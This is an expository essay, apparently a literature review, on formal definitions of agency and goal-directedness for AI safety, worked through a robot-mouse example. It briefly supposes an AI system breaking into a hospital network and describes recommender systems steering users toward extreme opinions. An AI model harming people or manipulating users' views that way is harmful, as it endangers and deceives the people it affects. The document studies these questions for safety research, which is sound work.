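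| Hypothesis about the mouse | Calculation | Probability of the ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Device that ignores the light and turns left at some fixed rate | $5!\,5!/11!$ | 1/2772 |
| Device with a separate rate for each position of the light | $(5!\,0!/6!)^2$ | 1/36 |
| Agent that wants the cheese, knows where it is and sometimes errs | $1/(11 \times 10)$ | 1/110 |
| Agent that wants the cheese and sees only the light | $1/(11 \times 1)$ | 1/11 |

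Observers who see the same ten turns can reach different conclusions about whether the mouse is an agent. One who doesn't know about the light compares 1/2772 with 1/110 and concludes that the mouse is an agent with probability 96%. One who knows about the light, but assumes that an agent would know where the cheese is, compares 1/36 with 1/110 and gets 25%. If she then considers that an agent might have only the light to guide it, following the light becomes the best action in all ten runs, so she compares 1/36 with 1/11 and gets 77%.

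The figure of 77% depends heavily on the devices she considers. A device with a separate rate for each position of the light has two unknown numbers, while the agent has one. If she replaces that device with one that follows the single rule "follow the light, with some error rate", the new device gives the ten turns a probability of 1/11, the same as the agent does. The two hypotheses then stay at 50% each however long the mouse runs, as they do for the thermostat. This seems right if she is judging by behavior alone, because programs A and B always turn the same way at this junction.

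An observer may also be unable to infer an agent's goal from its behavior. When a mouse can turn only two ways, seeking cheese with a 10% error rate produces the same behavior as avoiding cheese with a 90% error rate, so both goals get the same likelihood, 1/110. To tell which goal the mouse has, the observer would have to rule out error rates above one half.

Orseau and colleagues illustrate the method in a small grid world, where an object moves among walls and four colored balloons, each a possible goal. A device reacts only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. About $10^{14}$ deterministic rules meet this restriction, including one that moves the object along the walls. They report that the agent description fits some trajectories better and the device description fits others. They also let the attributed goal change partway through a trajectory, so a system that occasionally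 switches goals can still count as an agent.

The weights matter too. One natural choice is to give a weight of $2^{-\ell}$ to a device whose description takes $\ell$ bits. But any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a program that works out the best actions for a given goal, which lengthens the description by a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a prior that also penalizes computing time. Everything may then start to look like an agent, because the agent hypothesis isn't penalized for time spent planning, so they suggest a handicap for agents. They call the result a subjective probability, and allow that the prior could reflect the observer's own computing power and background knowledge.

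Another way to make the intentional stance exact, besides comparing predictions, is to test for consistency. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its being a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Consistency alone is a weak test, however. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) show that in their framework every system has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial, and most have several. A subjective definition therefore needs a further criterion, such as a comparison with the device description.

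In McGregor and colleagues' framework, the observer attributes a goal and an environment together, and asks whether the system's behavior is optimal for reaching that goal at least once in that environment. The beliefs the observer attributes can therefore depend on the goal. For example, a mouse that can't tell when it has reached the cheese might at first behave as if the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9. It goes left, senses nothing new, and then tries the right. Ordinary updating would leave the probability of left at 0.9. But if the cheese was on the left, the mouse has already succeeded and its next move makes no difference. That move matters only if the mouse has failed so far, in which case the cheese is on the right. So the observer can attribute to the mouse the belief that the cheese is on the right. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of update value-laden filtering.

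### Predicting the result but not the steps

An observer who can't predict a system's actions may still be confident about where they will lead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky expects them to arrive, even though he can't predict any particular turn. An observer who sees neither the lights nor the cheese is in the same position if the mouse faces ten of its junctions in a row. She gives any particular sequence of turns a probability of 1 in 1,024, yet she expects the mouse to get nine pieces of cheese on average and is about 99% sure it will get at least seven.

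Abram Demski calls this Vingean agency, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of predicting agents smarter than oneself. In the pure case, Bob thinks Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He doesn't have to share her goals, but he expects her actions to serve them at least as well as the best plan he could devise. He can't work out what she will do, so he can narrow his expectations further only by asking what would be good or bad for her goals.

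This is perhaps the best argument for a subjective definition in AI safety. If people build a system more capable than themselves, they will be in Bob's position. They won't be able to list its actions in advance, but if they know what it is aiming for, they can predict something about the outcome. The intentional stance is most useful here because other ways of predicting the system don't work.

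Demski points out that Bob has little use for a separate account of Alice's beliefs. If she wants cheese and turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. One commenter disagreed, giving a case where Alice has just invented general relativity and Bob is a mediocre physicist. Bob knows she believes that time and space are relative but doesn't know what that means, so he should keep predicting physical events with Newton's laws, even where they contradict her. Demski replied that Bob can believe the sentence "time and space are relative" without knowing what it means, and that he still does best to predict Alice from his own beliefs. A later comment added that Bob could keep using Newton's laws as an approximation without contradicting her. Demski was less sure about a case where Alice fills a whiteboard with mathematics that Bob can't even divide into equations, because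 Bob seems to need a special model of what she writes that doesn't follow from his own view of the world. Another commenter gave a simpler reason to track Alice's beliefs separately, which is that Bob may have seen evidence that she hasn't.

Theorems of the von Neumann and Morgenstern kind, by contrast, start from all the choices an agent would make, including choices between lotteries it will never face, and derive a utility function from them. Someone who knew all those choices would have no uncertainty left about the agent, so the theory excludes Vingean agency from the start.

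### Endorsement

In *Meaning & Agency*, Demski (2023) turns this idea into a definition. Alice is now the observer, and Bob is the system she is interpreting. She endorses Bob on some matter if learning his conclusion would lead her to adopt it. The formulas below are reconstructed from Demski's verbal definitions, and his notation may differ.

The simplest form concerns beliefs. Let $P_1$ be Alice's probabilities and $P_2$ Bob's. Alice *belief-endorses* Bob on a proposition $X$ if, for every value $p$ that she thinks his belief might have,

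$$P_1\big(X \mid \text{“}P_2(X) = p\text{”}\big) = p.$$

Conditional on Bob's probability for $X$ being $p$, Alice's is also $p$. Suppose they both think a coin is equally likely to land either way, and then only Bob sees it land. Alice doesn't know what he saw, but conditional on his being nearly certain of heads, she is nearly certain of heads too. Bob's belief is in quotation marks because, for Alice, it is an event in the world, like the position of a needle on a dial, and she is the one who interprets it as a probability for $X$. Demski's version of teleosemantics, which ties meaning to what a state is optimized to match, builds on this relation.

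The same pattern works for averages, but averages are not useful for choices. If Bob is picking one of three doors and his expected value is 2, he may favor door 2 or have no idea which door to pick. Demski therefore introduces a choice function $C_1(P, U)$, which gives the option Alice would pick with beliefs $P$ and utility function $U$. In simple cases she picks the option with the highest expected utility. Demski allows other methods because always finding the best option would require unlimited computing power, and few real systems would meet that standard.

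Alice *selection-endorses* Bob as optimizing $U$ if, for every option $a$ that he might choose,

$$C_1\big(P_1(\,\cdot \mid \text{“}C_2 = a\text{”}),\ U\big) = a.$$

Here $C_2$ is Bob's choice and $U$ scores the options themselves. For example, suppose Bob is looking for the shortest route on a printed map. The map determines the length of every route, but Alice hasn't calculated them, so she would copy Bob's answer.

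*Control endorsement* has the same form, except that the score also depends on the state of the world $\omega$. When Alice maximizes expected utility, the condition is

$$\arg\max_{a'}\ \mathbb{E}_1\big[\,U(\omega, a') \mid \text{“}C_2 = a\text{”}\,\big] = a.$$

In Demski's formal version of the intentional stance, Alice sees Bob as an agent if she control-endorses him as optimizing $U$. A smart thermostat can fit either form. It selects "on" or "off" by a score it can compute from what it senses, and it also controls the temperature of a whole house, most of which it can't sense. Alice has to build the thermostat's estimates of the house into $U$ in the first description, while in the second they count as its beliefs.

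Preference enters through $U$, the utility function that Alice attributes to Bob. It doesn't have to be her own, so she can see a burglar as an agent while hoping that he fails. If $U$ is her own utility function, Demski calls this *absolute endorsement*. Alice then wants Bob to do whatever he chooses, and Demski speculates that she should even be content for him to modify her own source code. The distinction is crucial for safety because a capable system with a hostile goal can have control without absolute endorsement.

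*Conditional endorsement* compares two systems. Alice endorses Carol given Bob if she would copy Carol's choice $c$ even when she also knows Bob's choice $b$:

$$C_1\big(P_1(\,\cdot \mid \text{“}C_3 = c\text{”}, \text{“}C_2 = b\text{”}),\ U\big) = c.$$

If she doesn't endorse Bob given Carol in the same way, she trusts Carol more. Demski introduced this form to recover something like degrees of agency, which a yes-or-no judgment doesn't provide.

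### What an observer of the mouse endorses

Take an observer who can see neither the light nor the cheese, but who knows that the light is right 90% of the time and that the mouse follows it. Supposing that the mouse turns left, her probability that the cheese is on the left is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

If she scores cheese as 1 and an empty corridor as 0, left is worth 0.9 to her and right 0.1, so she would go left as well. The same holds when the mouse turns right. She control-endorses the mouse as optimizing for cheese whether program A or program B is installed.

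She can test other utility functions in the same way. If she tries "avoid the cheese" and supposes that the mouse turns left, she would choose to go right, so the attribution fails. "Go left" fails whenever the mouse turns right. But "go where the light points" passes, because she can infer from the mouse's turn where the light points. Demski suggests that interpretations with simpler utility functions are better, which may or may not separate following the light from seeking cheese. It is a further question whether any fact determines which of the two is correct.

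Suppose the observer now learns about the numbers in the mouse's memory. B stores a reliability of 0.9, so its belief that the cheese is on the left is either 0.9 or 0.1. She would adopt the same number in each case, so she belief-endorses B. The variant stores 0.99. Given that it assigns 0.99 to the left, she still assigns only 0.9, so she doesn't adopt its belief, although she would still copy its turn. If the third corridor is open, with its certain piece of cheese worth 0.95, she would no longer copy the variant's turn either, because the variant follows the light to an option worth 0.9 on average.

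So an observer who knows the light well can't attribute the variant's overconfidence to it by belief-endorsing it. This is a problem because false beliefs cause accidents, and they are the beliefs a well-informed observer is least willing to adopt. She could instead judge from a standpoint where she knows less about the light and would accept 0.99, but then the definition must specify which standpoints she may use.

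The light also meets the condition. Supposing it shows left, the observer would go left, so she control-endorses the light as choosing the side with the cheese. A draft that happened to carry the smell of cheese from the correct corridor nine times in ten would pass too, and although the light could be traced to an agent, the engineer who set it up to mark the cheese, the draft could not. Endorsement picks out things worth copying, including some that are only good evidence. To exclude those, a defender of the definition would have to add the comparison with a device description, or a condition about how the correlation came about.

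An observer who can see the cheese would not follow the mouse when the light is wrong and leads it away from the cheese. She would disregard 10% of its turns, so the condition fails and she doesn't see the mouse as an agent that seeks cheese.

### Present probabilities and the observer's prior

One commenter on Demski's post proposed a simpler definition, in which Alice endorses Bob's belief when they assign the same probability. Demski replied that the asymmetry is important because Alice has to be able to endorse a belief she doesn't hold yet, and that people could never improve if they could endorse only those who already share their opinions.

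The definition refers to Alice's present conditional probabilities, which are what she now thinks supposing that Bob believes or chooses a certain thing, not what she would think after finding out that he does. Demski calls a relation based on her actual later update *deference*. For example, a patient endorses her doctor without deferring if she thinks that she probably has whatever illness the doctor diagnoses, but would refuse to believe the diagnosis if she heard it.

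Demski gives two reasons for using endorsement rather than deference. Alice can know her present conditional probabilities fairly accurately, but she would find it harder to know how she would really react. Endorsement also makes sense for things she will never learn, while deference would make Bob's agency depend on what would happen to her in situations that may never arise. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, a related idea in philosophy, requires people to endorse their own future beliefs. Demski treats endorsement as a relation that may or may not hold, since someone who plans to get drunk tonight has good reason not to endorse what she will believe at midnight.

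Alice's beliefs change as she watches, so the definition has to say which ones she should judge from. Demski tentatively suggests her prior, the beliefs she had before making any observations. Under his definition, Alice measures every choice by the expectations of one fixed distribution, so Bob does best by her standard if he is updateless, meaning he sticks to the policy that looked best at the outset instead of reconsidering after each observation. Demski infers that Alice should probably be updateless too. The observer who can see the cheese would then go back to what she thought before she looked. The mouse's turn is still worth copying according to those beliefs, so she can see the mouse as an agent again.

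### Agency that disappears on inspection

If agency depends on Alice's ignorance, it disappears once she knows enough. Demski himself says that Vingean agency vanishes when one looks at it too closely. If Alice knows all the relevant facts and can calculate their consequences, she learns nothing from Bob's choices and has no further use for treating him as an agent. Many people would say that a real property can't come and go with what an observer knows. Kagan and colleagues reject observer-relative definitions on these grounds.

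A commenter doubted that this is a problem. Someone who sees a helium balloon rise can explain it by the density of gases and Archimedes' principle, or in theory by adding up the forces from every molecule. The second method doesn't count against density as a concept, because any abstraction becomes unnecessary for someone who can effortlessly compute the lower level.

Demski accepted part of this, but he worried instead that expected utility theory, the best-developed account of agency, makes no empirical predictions by itself and has no clear connection to other notions of optimization. He compared this to trying to understand entropy without mentioning uncertainty. A physicist who described every atom exactly would have no place for entropy, and so no way to connect temperature with the atoms. Perhaps a theory of agency also has to include an uncertain observer.

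I find this persuasive as an account of why the concept is useful, 

but it leaves two inspectors free to reach different verdicts on the same weights. In practice the damage is limited. An inspector who could predict everything a system will do would already know whether it is dangerous, and nobody is in that position with a large neural network. Limited computing power also keeps agency in view. Demski understands roughly how ants find the food in his house, but most of the time it is cheaper for him to assume that they simply find it.

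### Children and weaker players

Demski states that people perceive agency when something is better at a task than they are. One commenter objected that adults outperform small children at nearly everything, yet children are plainly agents. Another commenter made the same point about chess. If Alice plays better than Bob, she won't endorse his moves, even if Carol, a beginner, would.

The mouse example shows how strict the condition is. Suppose the observer has her own light, which is right 95% of the time, independently of the mouse's. The two lights disagree in $0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 14\%$ of runs, and in those runs hers is right with probability $0.095/0.14$, or about 68%. She would therefore overrule the mouse whenever the lights disagree, so the mouse fails the test. Its turn is still informative, because when the lights agree her confidence rises from 95% to about 99.4%.

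Demski replied that children often surprise adults in pursuit of their own goals, and in those cases the definition does count them as agents. Demski added that where it doesn't, an adult can judge from a smaller perspective, a probability distribution limited in time, space or data. For example, an observer who disregards her own light would again copy the mouse. A third commenter said the result also depends on which actions are considered. An adult may be better than a child at deciding which toy to pick up, but would do worse if she had to choose the force for each of the child's muscles.

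These replies save the definition, but an observer with a small enough perspective would copy almost anything that does better than chance, including the draft that smells of cheese. The definition needs a rule for how small a perspective may be before the agency it reveals reflects only the observer's ignorance, and Demski doesn't give one.

### Experts who report on each other

Conditional endorsement was meant to rank systems by how far Alice trusts them. A ranking should be transitive, so if she endorses Y given X, and Z given Y, she should endorse Z given X. Demski expected this to hold but hadn't checked, and a commenter found a counterexample.

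Alice wants to match a hidden fair coin by playing 0 or 1. Y peeks at the coin and plays the right number, but fails with probability 1/4. Z does the same, but fails with probability 1/100. X plays 1 if Z has failed and 0 otherwise.

Given X and Y, Alice copies Y, because X's number gives no information about the coin and Y is right three times in four. Given Y and Z, she copies Z, because even when they disagree, the odds that Z is right are $0.99 \times 0.25$ to $0.01 \times 0.75$, or 33 to 1. Given X and Z, she copies Z unless X plays 1. This happens in one run out of a hundred and means that Z has failed, so she plays the opposite of Z's number.

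Demski accepted the counterexample and wondered whether some other measure would be transitive. The commenter guessed that the problem comes from experts who carry information about each other, and that one might have to exclude such information. That would be a serious restriction for AI systems that monitor other AI systems, since X is in effect a monitor that reports Z's failures. The counterexample leaves the basic definition of control endorsement intact, but it means Demski can't get a general scale of agency from pairwise comparisons like these.

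### Total trust

The philosopher Ben Levinstein suggested in a comment that Demski needs a different relation, called total trust. Leaving out some fine points, Alice totally trusts Bob if, for every quantity $V$ and every threshold $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_1\big[V \mid \text{“}\mathbb{E}_2[V] \ge t\text{”}\big] \ge t.$$

Supposing that Bob expects at least $t$, she expects at least $t$ too, though she doesn't have to match his exact number. According to Levinstein, this is equivalent to her being willing to let Bob make all her decisions if she is certain that he shares her basic preferences.

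His example of an underconfident expert shows why belief endorsement is too strict. Your probability of rain is 0.5, and the expert's will be either 0.6 or 0.4. Given that hers is 0.6, you are certain it will rain, and given that it is 0.4, you are certain it won't. You don't belief-endorse the expert, since you would never adopt 0.6 as your own probability. But you would rather bet with her probabilities than with yours. Suppose a ticket costs 0.55 and pays 1 if it rains. With your own 0.5, you decline and gain nothing. She buys it only when her probability is 0.6, and then it rains, so letting her decide gains you $0.5 \times 0.45 = 0.225$ on average.

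A mouse that stored 0.7 for the light would be underconfident in the same way. The observer wouldn't adopt its 0.7, but she would do at least as well by letting it choose corridors for her as by choosing without the light. The variant that stores 0.99 fails both tests, because she would do better to choose for herself when the third corridor is open.

For someone deciding whether to rely on a system, total trust therefore looks like the better relation. But it is very demanding, because overconfidence about any single quantity breaks it. *Local Trust*, a forum post, restricts total trust to a domain of expertise. For example, people should probably use a weather service's forecasts when deciding whether to take an umbrella, but ignore any it might offer of stock prices in ten years.

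Levinstein stresses that these conditions concern the truster's own reaction to the expert's probabilities, and that the expert's actual calibration doesn't settle whether the conditions hold. An observer who wrongly believed that the light was right 99% of the time could trust the variant completely at the junction, even though the variant would miss the cheese in one run out of ten.

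## Defining agents by what they achieve

Performance-based definitions of agency start from outcomes because that is where harm occurs. If an AI system breaks into a hospital's network and the ventilators stop, the patients are in the same danger whether the system planned the attack or followed learned rules, and whether or not anyone had thought of it as an agent. Researchers can apply such a definition to a network whose weights nobody can interpret, and can use it to compare a program, a person and natural selection on the same scale. But everything has effects, so the definition has to separate what a system achieved from what merely happened around it.

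### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks how small a target a system hits. His measure needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a baseline, the distribution $p$ of outcomes to expect if nothing were optimizing. For an outcome $x$, one adds up the baseline probability of every outcome at least as good as $x$ and takes the negative logarithm:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y).$$

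The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes gets $-\log_2(2/8) = 2$ bits. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because real targets are a tiny fraction of the possible outcomes. For example, someone shuffling a book's letters at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to match a play by Shakespeare.

If the baseline for the robot mouse is random turning, the baseline probability of finding the cheese is one half, so a run that ends at the cheese scores 1 bit. A run that ends in the empty corridor scores 0 bits, because every outcome is at least as good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) extends the measure from outcomes to actions by averaging. Programs A and B both follow a light that is right 90% of the time, so both average 0.9 bits. A mouse that turns at random averages 0.5 bits because it finds the cheese in half its runs, so the 0.9 should be compared with 0.5, not zero.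 Over ten junctions in a row, random turning finds nine or more pieces of cheese with probability 11/1024, so finding nine scores about 6.5 bits.

Because the measure uses only the order of the outcomes, it can give the worse system a higher score. Suppose the third corridor, with its certain piece of cheese worth 0.95, is open and the baseline mouse chooses among all three at random. Getting the large piece then scores $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, and getting the small piece scores $\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.58$. Program B takes the small piece every time and scores 0.58 bits. The overconfident variant, which stores 0.99 for the light, tries for the large piece and averages 1.43 bits. B does better by the values that both programs store, with 0.95 against 0.9, but the variant scores more than twice as high.

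*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by weighting each outcome by its utility above that of the worst outcome. In this example the fix makes things worse, since B falls to 0 bits while the variant keeps 0.87. The score also depends on which outcome is worst. Adding a disaster worth $-1000$ to the list, even one that never happens, raises B's score back up to 0.58. The post rejects the proposal because of this sensitivity and offers no replacement.

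Yudkowsky interprets the number of bits as a measure of how surprising such a good outcome would be without an optimizer, so a very good outcome is strong evidence for one. A commenter objected that the calculation leaves out the probability of the outcome if there is an optimizer. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. Orseau and colleagues do include the missing probability when they compare agents with devices.

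Applying the measure also requires knowing the system's preference ordering. Any string produced by thirty coin flips would be a one-in-a-billion success for a mind that wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky replies that attributing a preference is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of what happens next, and only if there is no better description that leaves out optimization. For a coin that always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is enough. He acknowledges that the second condition is more about what an observer can predict than about the physics, and that a sufficiently powerful mind might describe human brains as moving parts. So although the measure is defined by outcomes, the decision to apply it to a given system still depends on an observer.

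### Taking the agent out

Demski objects to the baseline. When a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport, the friend's turns are impressive compared with random ones, but Yudkowsky doesn't expect random turns, because he believes the friend is competent. To get a baseline on which arrival is unlikely, he has to set aside that belief while keeping his other beliefs about the world. Demski suspects that a written procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector". The measure could then only check agents that somebody had already identified.

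In the mouse example, the 50% baseline comes from replacing the program with random turning. If the analyst keeps program A and randomizes the light instead, success also falls to 50%, and the formula gives the light 0.9 bits. The mouse gets the credit only because the analyst chose to randomize its program rather than the light.

One commenter replied that finding a baseline often doesn't require removing anything. A hiker who climbs a hill expecting forest and sees a grid of suburban houses can use her actual expectations as the baseline, and infer from her surprise that some optimizing process was at work. If she has already identified the agent, she can compare it with a typical one, as people do when they admire how well a friend handled something. Demski agreed that people do this and get meaningful results, but he still doubted that there is a satisfying mathematical version that doesn't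 rely on detecting the agent first.

A more practical reply came up in another discussion of the measure. Suppose a messy room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without a cleaning robot. If the robot tidies it, the measure gives 11 bits, and this figure doesn't depend on any uncertainty about the robot. Anyone who objects to reasoning about imaginary worlds can run a controlled experiment, setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without.

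This is probably enough for a developer who wants to measure a program she installed herself, since she knows what to remove. It won't help her find an unknown optimizer inside a network, or decide which members of a group of AI systems are responsible for what the group does. Backups are also still a problem. If a spare mouse as reliable as B is standing by, cheese is found in 90% of runs without B, and B's successes count for 0.15 bits instead of 1.

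The measure also doesn't account for effort. One commenter pointed out that pressing a button that brings about the best possible world would count as vastly more optimization than pressing one that delivers a taco, though both are equally easy to press. Yudkowsky accepts this result and treats the impressiveness of a solution as a separate and messier quantity. Leaving out effort may even be an advantage for safety researchers, because a system that could cause a catastrophe by pressing one button is dangerous however easy the press is.

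### Success across many environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence, which they published in 2007, needs no baseline. It scores a policy $\pi$ by its success in every environment a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the policy's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum. A policy already has inputs and outputs, so the setup includes the boundary between system and world, and nobody has to remove anything. The rewards come from the environments, so a very capable system that cared about something else and ignored them would get a low score. The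 formula therefore measures how well a system pursues goals it is given, and can't be used to identify the goals it has.

The definition leaves open the prior, the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and no language is the correct one. Suppose there are only two environments, the usual junction and one where the light marks the wrong corridor nine times in ten. If the first has three quarters of the weight, program A scores $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and a mouse that always goes against the light scores 0.3. Reversing the weights swaps the two scores. One could even contrive a language whose shortest program generates a world that rewards following the light and gives no further reward after a single departure, and in that language A would be among the most intelligent agents possible. Even in a reasonable language,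 nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can find $K(\mu)$ in general.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed a related measure that brings back Yudkowsky's logarithm. It compares policies instead of outcomes, so a lucky run doesn't count. In simplified form, the intelligence of a policy $\pi$ relative to a utility function $U$ is

$$g(\pi \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\zeta,\pi'}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\zeta,\pi}[U]\big).$$

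The prior $\zeta$ gives the probability of each environment, and $\xi$ is a distribution over rival policies. The formula measures how rarely a policy drawn at random from $\xi$ does at least as well.

Both choices affect the result at the junction. A mouse that always responds to the light in the same way has four possible policies: always go left, always go right, follow the light, or do the opposite. Only following the light reaches 90%, so if $\xi$ gives each policy a probability of one quarter, A and B get 2 bits. If $\xi$ also includes policies that turn by chance, with every rate equally likely, the probability of drawing one as good as A is zero, and A's intelligence is infinite. If $\zeta$ assigns the same probability to the reversed light as to the usual one, every policy averages 50% and A gets 0 bits.

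Kosoy can also use the formula in reverse to infer an agent's goal. A utility function is more probable if it is simpler and if fewer random policies would score as well on it as the agent does. This adds a third prior, over utility functions. At the junction, only one policy in four achieves "find the cheese", and the same is true of "go where the light points", so the choice between these goals depends entirely on which is simpler under that prior.

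### Systems that recover from interference

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from any point in a broad set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, toward a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts from an estimate of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusts the estimate to shrink $(x^2-2)^2$. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct the error, and the final answer is the same. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change. A crew building a house from a blueprint also recovers if somebody takes down a wall overnight. Billiard balls in motion don't recover, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. Neither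 does a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after being pushed out of the old one.

The bottle cap fails on both counts. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule moved outside has no tendency to return. A ball in a valley passes, but only weakly. With a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can also cope with a barrier across the slope. Flint treats this as a difference of degree and measures it by robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. Two further scales are duality, how clearly the part that optimizes can be distinguished from the part it acts on, and retargetability, whether a microscopic change would send the system toward a different target. A tree is robust because it can grow back from a stump, but it is not dual because it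 has no separate part that optimizes the rest.

The junction with the mouse in it qualifies as an optimizing system, at least if 90% counts as predictable. With either program, the mouse sets off again if it is put back at the start, and it changes direction if the cheese moves to the other side and the light switches with it. Both programs are easy to retarget, B by changing the value of cheese from 1 to $-1$ and A by exchanging the words "left" and "right" in its two instructions, whereas no tiny change makes a ball roll uphill. So the definition distinguishes both mice from the ball, but it doesn't distinguish the mice from each other. Flint doesn't claim that it does, and treats goal-directed agents as a small class within the optimizing systems.

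Flint's definition sometimes doesn't settle whether a particular part of a system is an optimizer. Flint considers whether a man's liver optimizes his bank balance, and answers that the man and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking which organ does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a gap, since the definition leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent. This is also a problem for developers, who can retrain or switch off only a part of the system.

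Demski agrees that Flint's approach removes the unnatural baseline, and compares it with his own notion of endorsement, in which an observer would adopt another's choice as her own. Flint's definition requires dynamics that stay the same over time, so it suits a continuing goal, such as being president, better than a dated one, such as becoming president in 2030, whereas endorsement handles both. Flint's definition describes a physical system, while endorsement describes how somebody views it. Demski thinks the subjective notion is closer to what alignment is about, because it can express that people trust an optimizer and not just that it optimizes well. He also finds it more plausible that people could show they ought to endorse a certain AI than that they could model the world in enough detail to show that building it leads into a good basin. He suspects that Flint's definition has more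 trouble with systems that change people's values, but says he hasn't done the work to establish this.

Demski is still suspicious of letting the disturbances bear on questions of alignment, since many of them will never occur. But a developer doesn't know in advance which ones will. If she knew that the light would always work, she wouldn't need to ask what the mouse would do without it. Her difficulty is choosing which hypothetical disturbances to consider, since every system fails under some of them. A commenter suggested that the two accounts don't compete, because Flint explains optimization in general and Demski explains the special case of an optimizer that believes and chooses. Erosion, for example, fits only the general account, since it wears mountains down toward a predictable shape without any beliefs to endorse.

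### If its actions had different effects

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This definition also relies on hypothetical runs, but it identifies a part of the system, the policy, that would change. They contrast a firm with a rock. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as one chosen for the purpose, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would set a different price if its customers cared more about cost.

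Their mouse on ice shows how the test works in detail. The mouse chooses left or right, ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time, and finds the cheese on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right brings it to the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7.$$

Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials. Choosing right then succeeds with probability 0.3, and a mouse that cares about cheese switches to left. It also switches if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. So the mouse responds both to where the cheese is and to how slippery the ice is.

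The experimenter then cuts the link between the mouse's position and the cheese to find out which the mouse values for its own sake. Once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position mattered only as a means. A last check tests whether the mouse adapts for the sake of results. If it does, it should stop adapting altogether when its choice no longer affects anything. The procedure identifies both whether a system is an agent and what its goals are. Kenton and colleagues prove that it gives the right answer under strong assumptions, including that agents choose optimally after every change and never switch policy without a reason. Without those assumptions, it may identify a system as an agent when it isn't one.

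The rewired light marks the empty corridor nine times in ten. Program A keeps following it however many runs it gets, so it is not an agent by this test. If left alone, program B also fails, because it keeps multiplying by its stored 0.9 and makes the same mistakes. A mouse that revised the stored number after each run would pass, because it would start choosing the corridor the light does not mark once the number fell below one half.

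Once the engineer enters 0.1 on its map, B finds the cheese as often as before. Whether B has then passed depends on whether she informed it or altered it. She seems to have informed it, because she only needed to know how reliable the light is, and B worked out the better turn from that. To get the same improvement from A, she has to work out the better turn herself and write it into the rules, so the adaptation is hers. A is an agent only in combination with a programmer who would have written other rules for another light. The two programs therefore differ in agency, even though their results at the old junction were identical. The line between informing a system and altering it won't always be this clear, since further training of a neural network does both at once.

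Kenton and colleagues use recommender systems to show what the causal test can add to a safety analysis. Some of these systems nudge users toward extreme opinions, because extreme users click more predictably. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. According to an earlier analysis, such a system would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But developers commonly train the user model on past clicks. In that case, if people started reacting differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the policy that the system learns. By the causal test, the system is therefore influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

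### How well a goal predicts behavior

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of degree. They criticize the causal test because it depends on labelling some variables as mechanisms, the parts of a model that fix how its other variables behave. One can write the same causal model with or without these labels, but the test identifies an agent only in the labelled version. Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. MEG makes Dennett's idea precise in a different way from Orseau and colleagues, but it still depends on outcomes, because MacDermott and colleagues define a goal as an effect on the world.

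To predict from a goal, one has to say how competent the system is. For every level of success that a policy could reach by the utility function $U$, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it, so as to assume nothing else about the system. For a single choice $d$ in a situation $s$, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\big),$$

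where $\beta$ stands for competence. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the best action becomes certain. With $n$ possible actions, the goal-directedness of the observed policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\Big].$$

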